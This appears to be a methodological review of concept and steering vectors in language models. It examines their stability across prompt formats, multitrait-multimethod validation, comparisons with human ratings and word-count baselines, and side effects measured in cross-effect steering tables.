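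Scherbakov and colleagues explain this as an effect of register: a new format changes the register of the text, so directions that encode register rotate with it. But the formal-casual pair, the clearest contrast of register in the collection, is among the six most stable pairs. Another possibility is that concepts such as verbosity and stating one's assumptions apply mainly to an assistant's own answers, so their directions depend on whether the model reads the text as its own reply or as the user's.

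They also argue that a format change shifts all the concepts in a common way, because ten axes contain 71 to 75 percent of the total change, while changes in random directions would put under 1 percent there. Random directions are a weak baseline, because the concept vectors themselves are almost as concentrated, with 64 percent of their squared length on six axes in Qwen3-8B. Any change that stays within the directions the model normally uses would be similarly concentrated.

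Collecting more stories does not fix the disagreement between formats. How much a concept's vector rotates between formats is almost unrelated to how many stories the vector needs.

### One label, several directions

All the vectors discussed so far come from stories about a fixed pair of poles. Larger changes in how the vectors are built produce much lower agreement. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* built vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples, or the answer already filled in. Cosines between vectors built for the same behavior from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, although the vectors steered about equally well on average.

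Noise does not explain this disagreement. Prompts with an instruction and no filled-in answer gave very repeatable vectors, as did prompts with an instruction and examples. In both cases, ten pairs of texts were enough for a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from the full data. Yet the cosines among the types without a filled-in answer were only 0.32 to 0.44. The vectors may be repeatable because the instructions add much the same difference to every pair of texts. The lowest cosines also arise because the activation comes from the answer token when the answer is filled in, but otherwise from the token before, where the model is still computing what to output.

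In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the type of prompt fixed and varied its wording. For each of 20 concepts, such as humorous, hedging and evil, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposing prompts and 100 questions. Each combination of a prompt pair and a question gives one difference vector, so each concept has 500 per layer. Averaged over three models, differences between questions accounted for 42 percent of the variation in direction, and differences between prompt pairs for 16 percent. The remaining 42 percent was specific to particular combinations of question and prompt pair, and includes noise.

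Most of the sampling error in the average vector comes from the choice of prompt pairs, even though they account for the smallest share of the variation. Dividing each share by its degrees of freedom gives 16/4 = 4.0 for prompt pairs, 42/99 = 0.4 for questions and 42/396 = 0.1 for the rest. The last figure is the noise level, and subtracting it from the other two leaves 3.9 and 0.3. The three sources contribute to the sampling error in proportion to 3.9, 0.3 and 0.1, so prompt pairs account for about 90 percent of it. Five prompt pairs are too few for their effects to cancel in the average, as the effects of the 100 questions mostly do. A split-half test that divides only the questions would miss nearly all of this error, so the researcher should divide the prompt pairs as well.

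For "hallucinating" in Gemma 2 2B, two of the five prompt pairs give directions that point away from the other three at nearly every layer where Robertson and colleagues looked for outliers. In Gemma 3 27B, the outliers are a different two pairs. But this concept's direction is among the most stable of the 20 across questions, so testing it only with new questions would not reveal its sensitivity to the wording of the prompts.

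*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts vectors for traits such as assertiveness while the model plays different personas, and finds that a trait's vector also depends materially on the persona. The persona must change how the trait itself appears, because the subtraction would cancel any amount it added equally to every activation. For example, an assertive butler may insist politely, while an assertive pirate may make threats. If the vectors are extracted from replies the model writes, some of the difference may be in the replies rather than in how the model represents assertiveness. Having the model read the same texts under every persona would separate the two.

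### The multitrait-multimethod table

Whether a self-agreement of 0.87 or 0.40 is good enough depends on how similar the vectors for *different* concepts are. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave psychologists a way to compare the two, using one table of correlations between several traits measured by several methods. The design is fully crossed, so every method measures every trait (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026). For vectors, the traits become concepts, the methods become recipes and the correlations become cosines.

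The table below is an invented example with three concepts and two recipes, stories (S) and a model's replies (R). The values in parentheses are reliabilities, which replace each vector's cosine with itself, which is always 1. Bold values are for the same concept across the two recipes.

| | Fear, S | Trust, S | Honesty, S | Fear, R | Trust, R | Honesty, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, S | (0.96) | | | | | |
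| Trust, S | −0.11 | (0.96) | | | | |
| Honesty, S | −0.11 | 0.45 | (0.96) | | | |
| Fear, R | **0.63** | −0.13 | −0.13 | (0.95) | | |
| Trust, R | −0.13 | **0.63** | 0.32 | 0.30 | (0.95) | |
| Honesty, R | −0.08 | 0.20 | **0.40** | 0.34 | 0.56 | (0.95) |

Campbell and Fiske's criteria, which *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) applies to ergonomic assessments, carry over as follows:

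1. The reliabilities should be the highest values in the table.
2. The bold values should be well above zero.
3. Each bold value should be higher than the others in its row and column within the block that compares the two recipes.
4. Each bold value should also be higher than that concept's cosines with other concepts built by the same recipe.
5. The concepts should be related in the same pattern in every block.

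Fear and trust meet all five criteria. Honesty fails the fourth because its vector from replies is closer to the trust vector from replies (cosine 0.56) than to its own vector from stories (0.40). The honesty vector from replies has a reliability of 0.95, so more replies would not help. The construction method also affects the cosine between fear and trust, which is −0.11 in stories and 0.30 in replies.

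The numbers come from a simple model in which each vector has a part for the concept's meaning, a part common to its recipe and a part of its own. The recipe's part makes up 5 percent of the squared length in stories and 40 percent in replies, and the meanings of trust and honesty have a cosine of 0.5. None of the four cosines between trust and honesty equals 0.5, but together with the bold values they give it back:

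√(0.20 × 0.32) / √(0.63 × 0.40) = 0.50.

This is the correction for noise, but it uses agreement across recipes instead of across samples. It works only if the recipes have nothing in common. If the stories and the replies both run from something bad to something good, that shared slant raises the cosines between recipes as well, and the result is too high. The second recipe should therefore differ from the first as much as possible. If the contrast is a grand mean, it should also average over many concepts, so that centering hardly affects the average cosine.

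An incomplete table can still be useful. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applies two of the criteria to 56 existing benchmarks. It compares how strongly AI models' rankings correlate between benchmarks for the same concept and between benchmarks for different concepts. A researcher could compare vectors that different teams have published for one model in the same way. But if all the fear vectors came from stories and all the honesty vectors from replies, the comparison could not separate the effect of the concept from the effect of the construction method.

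### Warmth and empathy

Feature Stories reports figures that fill in part of a real table, with the two story-writing models as the methods. In Qwen3-8B, the vectors for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943. The median cosine between a concept's two vectors, one from each writer's stories, is only 0.87, so warmth might seem closer to empathy than to the warmth vector from the other writer's stories.

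But this compares one pair with a median, so it shows why the full table is needed, not that warmth fails the test. The two writers' vectors for warmth may agree much better than those for the median concept. The 0.943 also comes from vectors averaged over both writers. The relevant test is whether one writer's warmth vector is closer to the other writer's warmth vector than to the other writer's empathy vector. The stories are public, so anyone can compute these values for all 1,036 concepts without writing new texts.

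Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether close neighbors are distinguishable. For each concept, they divided the distance to its nearest neighbor by the error in estimating its own direction, measuring both as the sine of an angle. They took the neighbor's vector from the other half of the stories so that shared sampling errors could not make the two vectors look alike. A pair with a cosine of 0.943 (a sine of 0.33) and a typical self-agreement of 0.997 (a sine of about 0.08) would have a ratio of about 4. In all three models, every concept had a ratio above 2.4, so warmth and empathy are not two noisy estimates of one direction.

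The test counts only the error from sampling stories. The same two writers wrote the stories in both halves from the same sentence of guidance, so any effect of the writers or the guidance is the same in both and does not count as error. The writers' effect could be large. A self-agreement of 0.87 corresponds to a sine of 0.49, which would lower the ratio from about 4 to 0.7 if the distance between the concepts stayed the same. Measuring across writers would change that distance too, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

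### Whole profiles and single concepts

Two methods can appear to agree well overall while disagreeing about each concept. Harry and colleagues' study of Reddit posts followed Campbell and Fiske's design, with 26 psychological scales as the traits. One method started from dictionaries of emotional and social words, and the other from patterns that GPT-4o found in the text. The two methods' scores on the same scale had an average correlation of 0.06, and no scale's correlation exceeded 0.12. Correlations between different scales were similarly low, so the scales fail the second and third criteria.

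For each post, Harry and colleagues then correlated the 26 scores from one method with the 26 from the other, and these correlations averaged 0.71. They conclude that both methods capture the same constructs with different calibrations. But different calibrations can't explain the 0.06, because a correlation stays the same when one method's scores are all higher or more spread out than the other's.

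A likelier explanation is that some scales have higher average scores than others. The value scales run from −1 to 7 and the personality scales from 1 to 5, and profiles are compared using the raw scores. If both methods rate nearly everyone higher on benevolence than on gambling, any two profiles will be similar, even those of different people. To check this, one could correlate each post's profile from the first method with a different post's profile from the second. If the average correlation is still close to 0.71, the agreement doesn't depend on who wrote the post.

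Comparisons of concept vectors can have the same flaw. For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues listed its cosines with the other 1,035 concepts in one model and compared the list with the same concept's list in another model. The median rank correlation was 0.987. But many concepts lie close to the axis from bad to good and therefore have similar lists. Warmth in Qwen might match empathy in Llama almost as well as it matches warmth in Llama. This correlation is evidence about individual concepts only if mismatched pairs score clearly lower.

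### Measurement invariance

Psychologists who give one questionnaire to two groups check for measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire works the same way in both. A standard model of a person's answer to one question is

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error.

The loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and the intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero. The weakest form of invariance, configural invariance, requires the same questions to go with the same traits in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. Lin points out that comparing average scores between people and language models requires scalar invariance, or a version of it for ranked answers.

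For concept vectors, the groups are datasets. The counterpart of configural invariance is that the concepts have the same pattern of cosines within each dataset, but this does not justify taking cosines between vectors from different datasets. Suppose fear is (1, 0) and trust is (0, 1) in stories, and both are rotated by 30 degrees in replies, to (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87). The cosine between fear and trust is 0 in each dataset. Across datasets, each concept has a cosine of 0.87 with itself, the same as the median across the two story writers. But the rotation alone gives fear from stories a cosine of −0.5 with trust from replies, and trust from stories a cosine of +0.5 with fear from replies.

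If a concept's two vectors have a cosine of r, the second can have a cosine of up to √(1 − r²) with a vector perpendicular to the first. This limit is 0.49 for r = 0.87 and 0.31 for r = 0.95. A fear vector built from stories and an honesty vector built from replies could therefore have a substantial cosine even if the concepts have no similarity in meaning. A researcher has to build at least some concepts' vectors with both methods to find out how much changing the method rotates them.

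Readings of stories and replies may not be comparable even if they share an honesty direction. A text's reading along an honesty vector can be modeled like an answer to a questionnaire item, as an intercept plus a loading times the amount of honesty in the text. If the loading differs between stories and replies, the same two-point difference in readings corresponds to a larger difference in honesty for one than for the other. If the intercept differs, a threshold that separates honest from dishonest stories may label every reply honest.

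Accurate classification across groups does not rule out a constant shift in the readings. Ranking one writer's stories with a vector built from the other writer's stories only compares the ranked stories with each other, so adding a constant to all their readings doesn't change the ranking. Scherbakov and colleagues rescaled the readings before comparing different concepts, because the readings can have different centers and spreads. Rescaling within each dataset would give stories and replies the same average reading, but it would also erase any real difference in average honesty between them.

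The five prompt formats allow a cleaner test because the same story, with the same amount of honesty in it, can be a user's message in one run and the assistant's reply in another. If the readings of all stories shift by the same amount between formats, the intercept depends on the format. If the readings of honest stories shift more than those of dishonest ones, the loading also depends on the format.

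## Checks against human ratings and word statistics

Two methods can produce similar vectors for a concept because they share a flaw, for example if the stories used in one and the replies used in the other both focus on suspicion when the concept is jealousy. Researchers therefore also compare families of vectors with data from outside the model, such as people's ratings, or with simple counts of the words in the texts. A match with human ratings supports the vectors, while a match with word counts leaves open what the network itself contributed.

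### Representational similarity analysis

A vector from Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers and one from the 27B model has 4,608, so the cosine between them is undefined. People's ratings aren't in an activation space. Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares similarities instead of vectors. The researcher takes one list of concepts, computes how similar every pair is within each system, and correlates the two tables.

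Suppose a model's cosines are 0.6 for fear and anger, −0.2 for fear and joy, and −0.1 for anger and joy. If people rate the similarity of the same pairs as 5, 1 and 2, the correlation between the two lists is 0.99, even though the two scales are different.

Some studies compare the two tables by cosine instead of correlation. For emotion vectors measured from their grand mean, this makes almost no difference, because the entries already average about zero. When Hollowell compared layers of Gemma 2 27B both ways, the results differed by at most 0.00004. For vectors measured from one outside baseline, the choice could matter a lot. If two unrelated tables both have entries that average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, their cosine is 0.49/0.50 = 0.98, while their correlation is 0.

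The entries of a table aren't independent, since each concept appears in many pairs. The usual significance test therefore shuffles the concepts' labels in one table and recomputes the correlation thousands of times. A significant result shows only that the two tables share some structure, which could be just a division of the concepts into good and bad.

### Agreement between models

Different models produce very similar tables of this kind. The median rank correlation for a concept was 0.987 in the study by Scherbakov and colleagues, and the tables for Hollowell's six Gemma 2 models had similarities above 0.99. The differences between the Gemma models are only slightly larger than resampling the stories would explain.

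Hollowell also tested whether one model's vectors predict another's. For each pair of models, Hollowell fitted a rotation and a single change of scale on four fifths of the emotions, then used them to predict the second model's vectors for the rest. Across the fifteen pairs, only one of 2,565 predictions was closer to another emotion's vector than to the right one.

This agreement makes it unlikely that the geometry is an accident of one training run or an error in one extraction. It doesn't show that the vectors measure the right concepts, because the models have too much in common. As with the principal axes, any bias in the stories would affect the vectors from every model. The six Gemma models also share a tokenizer and much of their training data. Even models from different companies learned from overlapping text and could share its stereotypes.

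The agreement doesn't require the network's layers. Hollowell repeated the prediction test with vectors built only from the models' token-embedding tables. In all thirty combinations of source and target model, the predicted vector for each held-out emotion was closest to that emotion's actual vector.

### Forty-five rated emotions

The ratings that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977 come from 300 people and cover only 45 of the 171 emotions. In the 27B base model, the first axis has a correlation of 0.72 with pleasantness, and the second has a correlation of 0.67 with arousal. Resampling the 45 emotions gives a 95 percent interval of 0.54 to 0.85 for pleasantness and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlation of 0.81 with pleasantness is inside the first interval, so Hollowell doesn't treat the difference between the two models as established.

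These intervals are wide because few emotions were rated, so more stories would not narrow them. Two larger sets of ratings, covering 161 and 126 of the emotions, change some results. With these sets, the correlation between arousal and the second axis of the 27B base model is 0.64 and 0.50, respectively. The apparent improvement in the arousal correlation from the 2B to the 27B base model, which already depended on the choice of layer, shrinks from 0.17 with the 1977 ratings to 0.06 and 0.08 in Hollowell's reruns.

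Ratings of pleasantness and arousal also test little of the geometry. Each emotion gets only two numbers, and the two matching axes account for about 40 percent of the variance in the 27B base model. A model could place guilt and shame wrongly relative to each other and still score well, as long as both came out unpleasant.

Using more words doesn't remove this limit. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese words associated with 26 emotions. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of features of which only a few are active at once, and then reduced the features to three dimensions. All three dimensions correlated significantly with rated valence and arousal. But the reduction used the emotion labels, and a dimension that separates words for joy from words for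 fear will correlate with valence because joy and fear differ in valence. With 9,000 words, even a correlation of 0.05 would be significant.

### Personality traits in people and in a model

Testing the whole geometry requires people's judgments of how concepts relate to each other. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) used an online quiz in which volunteers had given 77 million ratings of fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. After filtering, each scale had a profile of average ratings across 2,000 characters, and the similarity of two scales was the correlation between their profiles. Noise in this table is negligible, since tables from random halves of the quiz sessions had a correlation of 0.998.

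Geng and colleagues built the model's table using Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. They told it to be a character with a particular trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning", and asked what it would do in ten everyday scenarios. They used five such characters for each pole of a scale. They then followed the method for persona vectors, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and activations from layer 20.

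For 385 scales, the correlation between the human table and the model's table was 0.765. Geng and colleagues then repeated the comparison in several ways:

| Comparison | Correlation with the human table |
|---|---|
| all 385 scales | 0.765 |
| without pairs of near-synonyms | 0.708 |
| with the main axis removed from the model's vectors | 0.614 |
| 220 scales, prompts with character and trait | 0.775 |
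| the same 220 scales, character only | 0.707 |
| the same 220 scales, trait only | 0.635 |

Near-synonyms therefore explain little of the match. The main axis, which is about intellect and competence, also explains little of it. Removing this axis from the vectors lowers the correlation partly because the human table still contains the corresponding dimension. The second axis, about warmth, remains in the vectors, so this test doesn't show how much of the match comes from distinctions finer than warmth and competence, the two dimensions psychologists have found in people's impressions since the 1960s.

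The last three rows matter most. Geng and colleagues chose the characters for each pole by their ratings in the same quiz that supplied the human table. If the same characters score high on two scales, the prompts for those scales will tend to use the same characters, and replies in the same roles give similar vectors. The 385 scales used ten characters each but only 877 different characters in total, so the average character was used for more than four scales. Some of the human table's pattern could enter the model's table this way. Prompts that named a character but no trait still reached 0.707.

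The prompts that name only a trait avoid this problem, so 0.635 is the safer figure, though it may be somewhat too low. When told only to be cruel or dishonest, the model often did not fully comply, and a third of the morally loaded scales had too few usable replies for the harmful pole. Naming characters may have raised the correlation by producing clearer examples. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving each scale characters that no other scale uses.

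Geng and colleagues also tested the vectors on dialogue from 256 characters who had not appeared in the prompts. For each character, they measured the model's activations along all 385 vectors and correlated the resulting profile with people's ratings of that character. The median correlation was 0.33, higher than in any of 10,000 random reassignments of the traits. But as with the Reddit profiles, this test doesn't rule out that the profiles match the ratings only because both reflect the average character. They don't report comparing one character's dialogue with another character's ratings, which would help check this.

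For about 5 percent of the characters, the correlation was negative. Geng and colleagues attribute this to a difference between how a character talks and what the character is like. Little John's blunt lines, for example, read as cold, though people rate him as a warm companion. The vectors appear to measure how a character talks, and disposition only as far as the character's way of talking reveals it.

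Even a perfect match with human ratings would not show that a model has learned how traits correlate in real people. Shweder and D'Andrade argued around 1980 that people rating others from memory partly reproduce similarities between the trait words. A model could match that part of the ratings by learning which words have similar meanings.

### Word associations

Giving the same test to simpler systems can show how much of a match comes from word meaning in general. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) did this for 5,000 nouns in eight language models. It compared each model's activations with the model's own word associations, not with people's, so it examines whether a model's behavior reveals its internal geometry.

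The study collected the associations with two tasks. In forced choice, the model was given a word and sixteen candidates and picked the two most closely related to it. This was repeated until every other noun had been a candidate once. In free association, the model wrote five words associated with a given word. Words that drew similar responses counted as similar. The study compared the resulting similarity tables with the cosines between the words' activations at each layer.

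The forced-choice tables matched the activations much better than the free-association tables did, although both came from the same model. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the data, because forced choice gives information about every pair of nouns, while free responses are scattered over an open vocabulary and rarely overlap. A low match between a model's concepts and people's free associations may likewise be due to the task.

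The baselines were FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, the older language model BERT, and the average geometry of the other seven models. Forced-choice similarities predicted the activations for new words better than these baselines alone. This is stronger evidence than a raw correlation because it concerns what is particular to one model rather than what any system trained on a lot of text would learn.

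### Vectors from the embedding table

Emotion vectors have a similar baseline that uses only the model's token embeddings, without running any layer of the network. Hollowell looked up the embedding of every token from the 50th onward in each story, averaged the embeddings for each emotion, subtracted the grand mean, and cleaned the vectors as usual.

If f(w) is the share of token w in an emotion's stories and E(w) is its embedding, the average is

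sum over all tokens of f(w) × E(w).

It depends only on how often each token occurs, not on word order, grammar or context. The table compares these vectors with those from the analysis layer of each of the six models. The last four rows are for the 27B base model only.

| Measure | Embedding table | Analysis layer |
|---|---|---|
| first axis and rated valence | 0.48–0.51 | 0.71–0.78 |
| second axis and rated arousal | 0.13–0.18 | 0.36–0.67 |
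| cosine of *afraid* and *scared* | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| cosine of *joyful* and *happy* | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| cosine of *compassionate* and *empathetic* | 0.954 | 0.965 |
| similarity to the analysis layer's table of cosines | 0.882 | 1 |

These results considerably weaken the claim that the network's layers organize the emotions. The close pairs and much of the larger arrangement are already present in the embeddings, before the first layer. But the embeddings are also learned in training, so they show that the model has learned which words belong together, not that it needs to process the stories to arrange the emotions.

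The embeddings explain only part of the valence correlation, which rises from 0.48 to 0.72 through the layers of the 27B base model. The share of variance that the ratings account for therefore rises from 23 to 52 percent. Hollowell did not measure whether the later axis continues the one in the embeddings or is a new direction that correlates with the same ratings.

Arousal seems to come almost entirely from the layers. This may be because pleasantness is mostly in the words and arousal mostly in the situation, a possibility Hollowell mentions but could not test. But the low figures are for the second axis alone, and arousal can easily fall on the third instead. Fitting several axes of the embedding-table vectors would be a fairer test.

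The layers also change the table of cosines, and they change it in much the same way in every model. Suppose all six models had identical tables at the embeddings, each model's table at the analysis layer had a similarity of 0.882 to its table at the embeddings, and the parts added by the layers were unrelated between models. The models' tables at the analysis layer would then have a similarity of only 0.882² = 0.78 to each other. The actual similarities are above 0.99, so under the first two assumptions the added parts have a similarity of about 0.96 between models. Shared word counts alone could not explain this, though the shared stories still could.

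In the 27B base model, most of this change happens between layers 22 and 26. The similarity to the analysis layer's table stays near 0.9 through layer 21, reaches 0.98 by layer 26, and then approaches 1.

### Counting words

Even an embedding contains learned information about a word's meaning. A bag-of-words baseline leaves that out too and describes each emotion only by how often each word occurs in its stories.

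Hollowell used bag-of-words descriptions, which require no model or fitting, to check the prediction test between models. To keep shared stories from producing matches, Hollowell built one model's vectors from 50 of the 100 topics and the other's from the remaining 50. The fitted rotations then placed 87 to 92 percent of the held-out emotions nearest to their own vector. The bag-of-words descriptions matched emotions across the same two sets of topics 88 percent of the time, and removing the names of emotions made no difference. Guessing would succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

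Success at this task therefore isn't evidence that two networks organize emotions alike. Stories about the same emotion use much the same words whatever their topic, so a method that uses only vocabulary can easily identify the emotion, even with 171 possible answers and new topics. This result doesn't weaken the findings about the arousal axis or the changes between layers, which the task doesn't measure.

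### Removing the telling words

Scherbakov and colleagues tested the role of vocabulary more directly by removing the most indicative words and rebuilding the vectors. Most of the new vectors had a cosine above 0.9 with the originals, but for one concept it was 0.78. A cosine of 0.9 means that 19 percent of the new vector's squared length lies outside the original direction, and a cosine of 0.78 means that 39 percent does.

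This rules out the simplest lexical explanation, that a handful of keywords determines each vector, but the vectors could still depend on vocabulary as a whole. Suppose a vector were only the sum of the effects of 500 words, all equally large and perpendicular to each other. Removing 25 of the words would leave a cosine of √(475/500) = 0.97 with the original. A useful control would be to remove the same words and rebuild the embedding-table vectors. If their cosines with the originals also stay above 0.9, the test doesn't distinguish a vector that depends on context from one that depends on word counts.

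Readings on ordinary text also suggest that the emotion vectors do not simply detect keywords. Hollowell searched 47,274 documents for each emotion vector's highest readings. Of the 3,420 top documents, 148 contained the emotion's own word, and the highest reading fell on that word in only 9 of them. About half of the vectors had their single highest reading on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "didn't". The surrounding passages were often emotional, but the position of the highest reading did not show where the emotion was expressed.

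Another of Hollowell's checks on ordinary text is weaker than it looks. In the documents with the highest readings, Hollowell correlated the readings of every pair of emotions across tokens. These correlations had a correlation of 0.91 with the cosines between the vectors. But the correlation between two vectors' readings is their covariance-weighted cosine, so we should expect some match with the ordinary cosines whatever the vectors represent. The right comparison would be with random directions that have the same cosines.

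### The first axis and product reviews

An axis can also be tested on material unlike the texts used to build it. Scherbakov and colleagues compared the valence axis from their family of vectors with a direction derived from product reviews and found a cosine of about 0.3.

That is far above chance for random directions, but low for this family. The axis accounts for about 24 percent of the vectors' total squared length, so a typical concept has a cosine of about 0.5 or −0.5 with it. The reviews are further from the axis than most of the concepts.

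One explanation for the low cosine is that "valence" is too broad a name. The pairs closest to the axis, such as collaboration against sabotage, concern how people treat each other, while a complaint about a disappointing kettle does not. The other explanation is that reviews and stories differ in length, tone and format, which may have affected the vectors built from them. Readings could help decide between the two explanations. If the story axis ranks favorable reviews above unfavorable ones almost without error, it contains general approval despite the low cosine.

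### Why a lexical baseline is a floor

A defender of concept vectors can reply that vocabulary is part of how people express concepts. Writers convey fear with words like "trembling" and "footsteps", and readers recognize fear from those words, so a vector for fear that ignored them would be worse. On this view, the success of a word count shows that the texts express the concept clearly, and it sets a baseline that a vector has to outperform to support a claim about the network.

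The reply is sound, but it also means that we learn nothing about the network from a similarity at or near the floor. If the vectors for trust and honesty have a cosine of 0.6 both in the embedding table and in a middle layer, the simplest explanation is that stories about trust and stories about honesty use similar words. The layers might have computed the same similarity independently, but the matching cosines aren't evidence of that.

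For a whole table, a partial correlation measures what lies above the floor. Let h be the correlation between the human table and the model's, and suppose that a table built from word counts has the same correlation w with both. The correlation between the human table and the model's, with the word counts held constant, is then

(h − w²) / (1 − w²).

For the correlation of 0.635 that Geng and colleagues found with prompts without characters, the partial correlation is 0.51 if w is 0.5 and 0.28 if w is 0.7. If people also judge traits partly by the words that go with them, the partial correlation removes some real agreement, so the true value probably lies between the partial and full correlations.

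The height of the floor depends on the kind of concept. It is high for states such as fear, which have a rich vocabulary of their own, but can be zero for the direction of a relation. "Katherine trusts Alice" and "Alice trusts Katherine" contain the same words, so two sets of stories that mirror each other exactly have identical embedding-table averages, and any difference between their activations must come from the layers. The same is true of the bread paragraph, which is word-for-word identical in the two stories about the wallet.

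## Whether similar vectors have similar effects

Two concept vectors may be similar in a way that matches human ratings and goes beyond shared vocabulary, but that similarity may not affect the model's behavior. Experiments can test whether it does. If the vectors for trust and honesty are close because the model treats the concepts alike, steering with the trust vector should make its replies more honest as well as more trusting, and readings along the trust vector should separate honest texts from dishonest ones.

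### Cross-effect tables

To test the steering prediction for a whole family, a researcher steers with each vector in turn and scores the output for every concept. In this cross-effect table, the entry Eᵢⱼ is the change in the score for concept j from steering with the vector for concept i. The diagonal entries are the intended effects, and the rest are side effects.

Some scores move more easily than others, so a side effect on honesty should be divided by the honesty vector's own effect on honesty, which gives Eᵢⱼ / Eⱼⱼ. Suppose each concept's score were proportional to the reading along its vector, and all vectors had the same length. Steering with the trust vector would then raise the honesty score by the honesty vector's own effect times the cosine between the two vectors, so the table of ratios would equal the table of cosines. Real ratios can differ from cosines. For example, the effect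 of trust on honesty need not equal the effect of honesty on trust, whereas the cosine is the same in both directions.

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, measured the values in both tables for three parts of empathy in replies to people seeking support: acknowledging feelings, interpreting the person's situation, and exploring it with questions. They built a difference-in-means vector for each part and steered three models at layer 15. Classifiers scored 200 replies per setting on a scale from 0 to 2. The ratios below come from their figures for Mistral-7B.

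| Pair | Cosine | Effect of the first on the second | Effect of the second on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| acknowledging, exploring | +0.09 | −0.20 | −0.33 |
| acknowledging, interpreting | −0.25 | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| exploring, interpreting | −0.53 | −0.31 | −0.20 |

The vectors were not scaled to a common length, so only the signs of their effects are strictly comparable with the cosines. The acknowledging and exploring vectors are nearly perpendicular, yet each lowered the other's score. Ha and colleagues suggest that questions may replace sympathetic words in a reply.

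They also conclude that the signs of the cosines predict the side effects that involve interpreting. Of the twelve such effects at positive strength across the three models, eight have the predicted sign, three have the opposite sign and one is zero. In Llama and Qwen, steering toward interpreting slightly raised exploring, although this pair has the most negative cosine.

Several of these effects are too small to mean much. The classifier for exploring scored almost every reply 0 or 2, so switching one reply between those scores changes the average over 200 replies by 0.01. In Mistral, the ratio of −0.20 for interpreting on exploring is a net loss of one reply divided by a net gain of five.

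Another test is to steer with two vectors at once. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) calls a pair of persona vectors destructive if each trait's score falls by more than 20 points out of 100 compared with steering for that trait alone. Some of this drop may be due to geometry. Adding two vectors of length 1 with cosine c moves the activation by 1 + c along each, so vectors with a negative cosine weaken each other before any later layer processes the activation.

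### Confusions in the judge

The scores in such tables usually come from another language model, which may conflate concepts whose vectors are similar. If this judge tends to rate warm replies as honest, steering toward warmth will raise the honesty score even when the replies are no more truthful. The cross-effect table would then match the cosine table because the judge and the steered model learned the same association.

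The choice of judge can change the result considerably. When Ha and colleagues steered toward interpreting, the classifier's score rose by 0.16 to 0.35, depending on the model. GPT-5-mini judged the same replies with the same rubric, and the scores it gave changed by only −0.06 to +0.09. It had given the unsteered replies at least 1.75 out of 2, so there was little room for improvement.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, two language models scored the same steered replies for three traits, and their scores showed matching trends. This makes it less likely that the trends come from a quirk of one judge, but both models could confuse the same concepts. A better check is to give the judge texts that differ in one concept but not the other, such as a lie told warmly and the same lie told coldly. If the warm lie gets a higher honesty score, the difference shows how much warmth raises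 that score.

Measuring actions also depends less on the judge's impression. *Persona Vectors in Games* recorded both the model's altruism ratings and its choices, such as how much money it shared in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to divide a sum.

### Making the vectors perpendicular

If overlap between vectors causes side effects, removing the overlap should reduce them. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* tested this for three sets of traits in three model families. Effective rank, a count of independent axes, was 97 to 99 percent of the maximum for the Big Five and for the Myers-Briggs types, and 85 percent for an ad hoc collection of traits. The paper then made the vectors perpendicular with the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each vector its overlap with the earlier ones in the list. Behavior hardly changed, which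 the paper calls a gap between geometry and behavior.

Nearly perpendicular vectors change very little when they are made exactly perpendicular. If effective rank behaves like the participation ratio, it equals its maximum divided by 1 + q, where q is the average sum of a vector's squared cosines with all the others. When effective rank is 97 percent of the maximum, q is 0.03, and at 85 percent it is 0.18. Even the last vector in the list, which changes most, loses only about a fraction q of its squared length. Its cosine with its old direction is about 0.98 in the first case and 0.91 in the second, so we should expect the original and adjusted vectors to behave similarly.

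In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) started from Big Five vectors that overlapped more. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B toward and away from each trait while the models answered interview questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored all five traits from 1 to 5. An effect is the score when steering toward the trait minus the score when steering away. They compared the original vectors with a soft version, which removes half the overlap from pairs with a cosine above 0.5, and with a strictly perpendicular version. The table averages their results over the five steered traits, using absolute values for the side effects.

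| Model | Vectors | Intended effect | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | soft | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | strictly perpendicular | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral-8B | original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral-8B | soft | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ministral-8B | strictly perpendicular | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Strict separation lowered the largest side effect by about 7 percent in Llama and 15 percent in Ministral. The full cross-effect table for the strictly perpendicular vectors in Llama shows the side effects that remained. Each effect is divided by the effect that the scored trait's own vector has on that trait.

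| Steered trait | Effect on openness | Effect on conscientiousness | Effect on extraversion | Effect on agreeableness | Effect on neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.74 | −0.92 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.50 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.70 | −0.62 |
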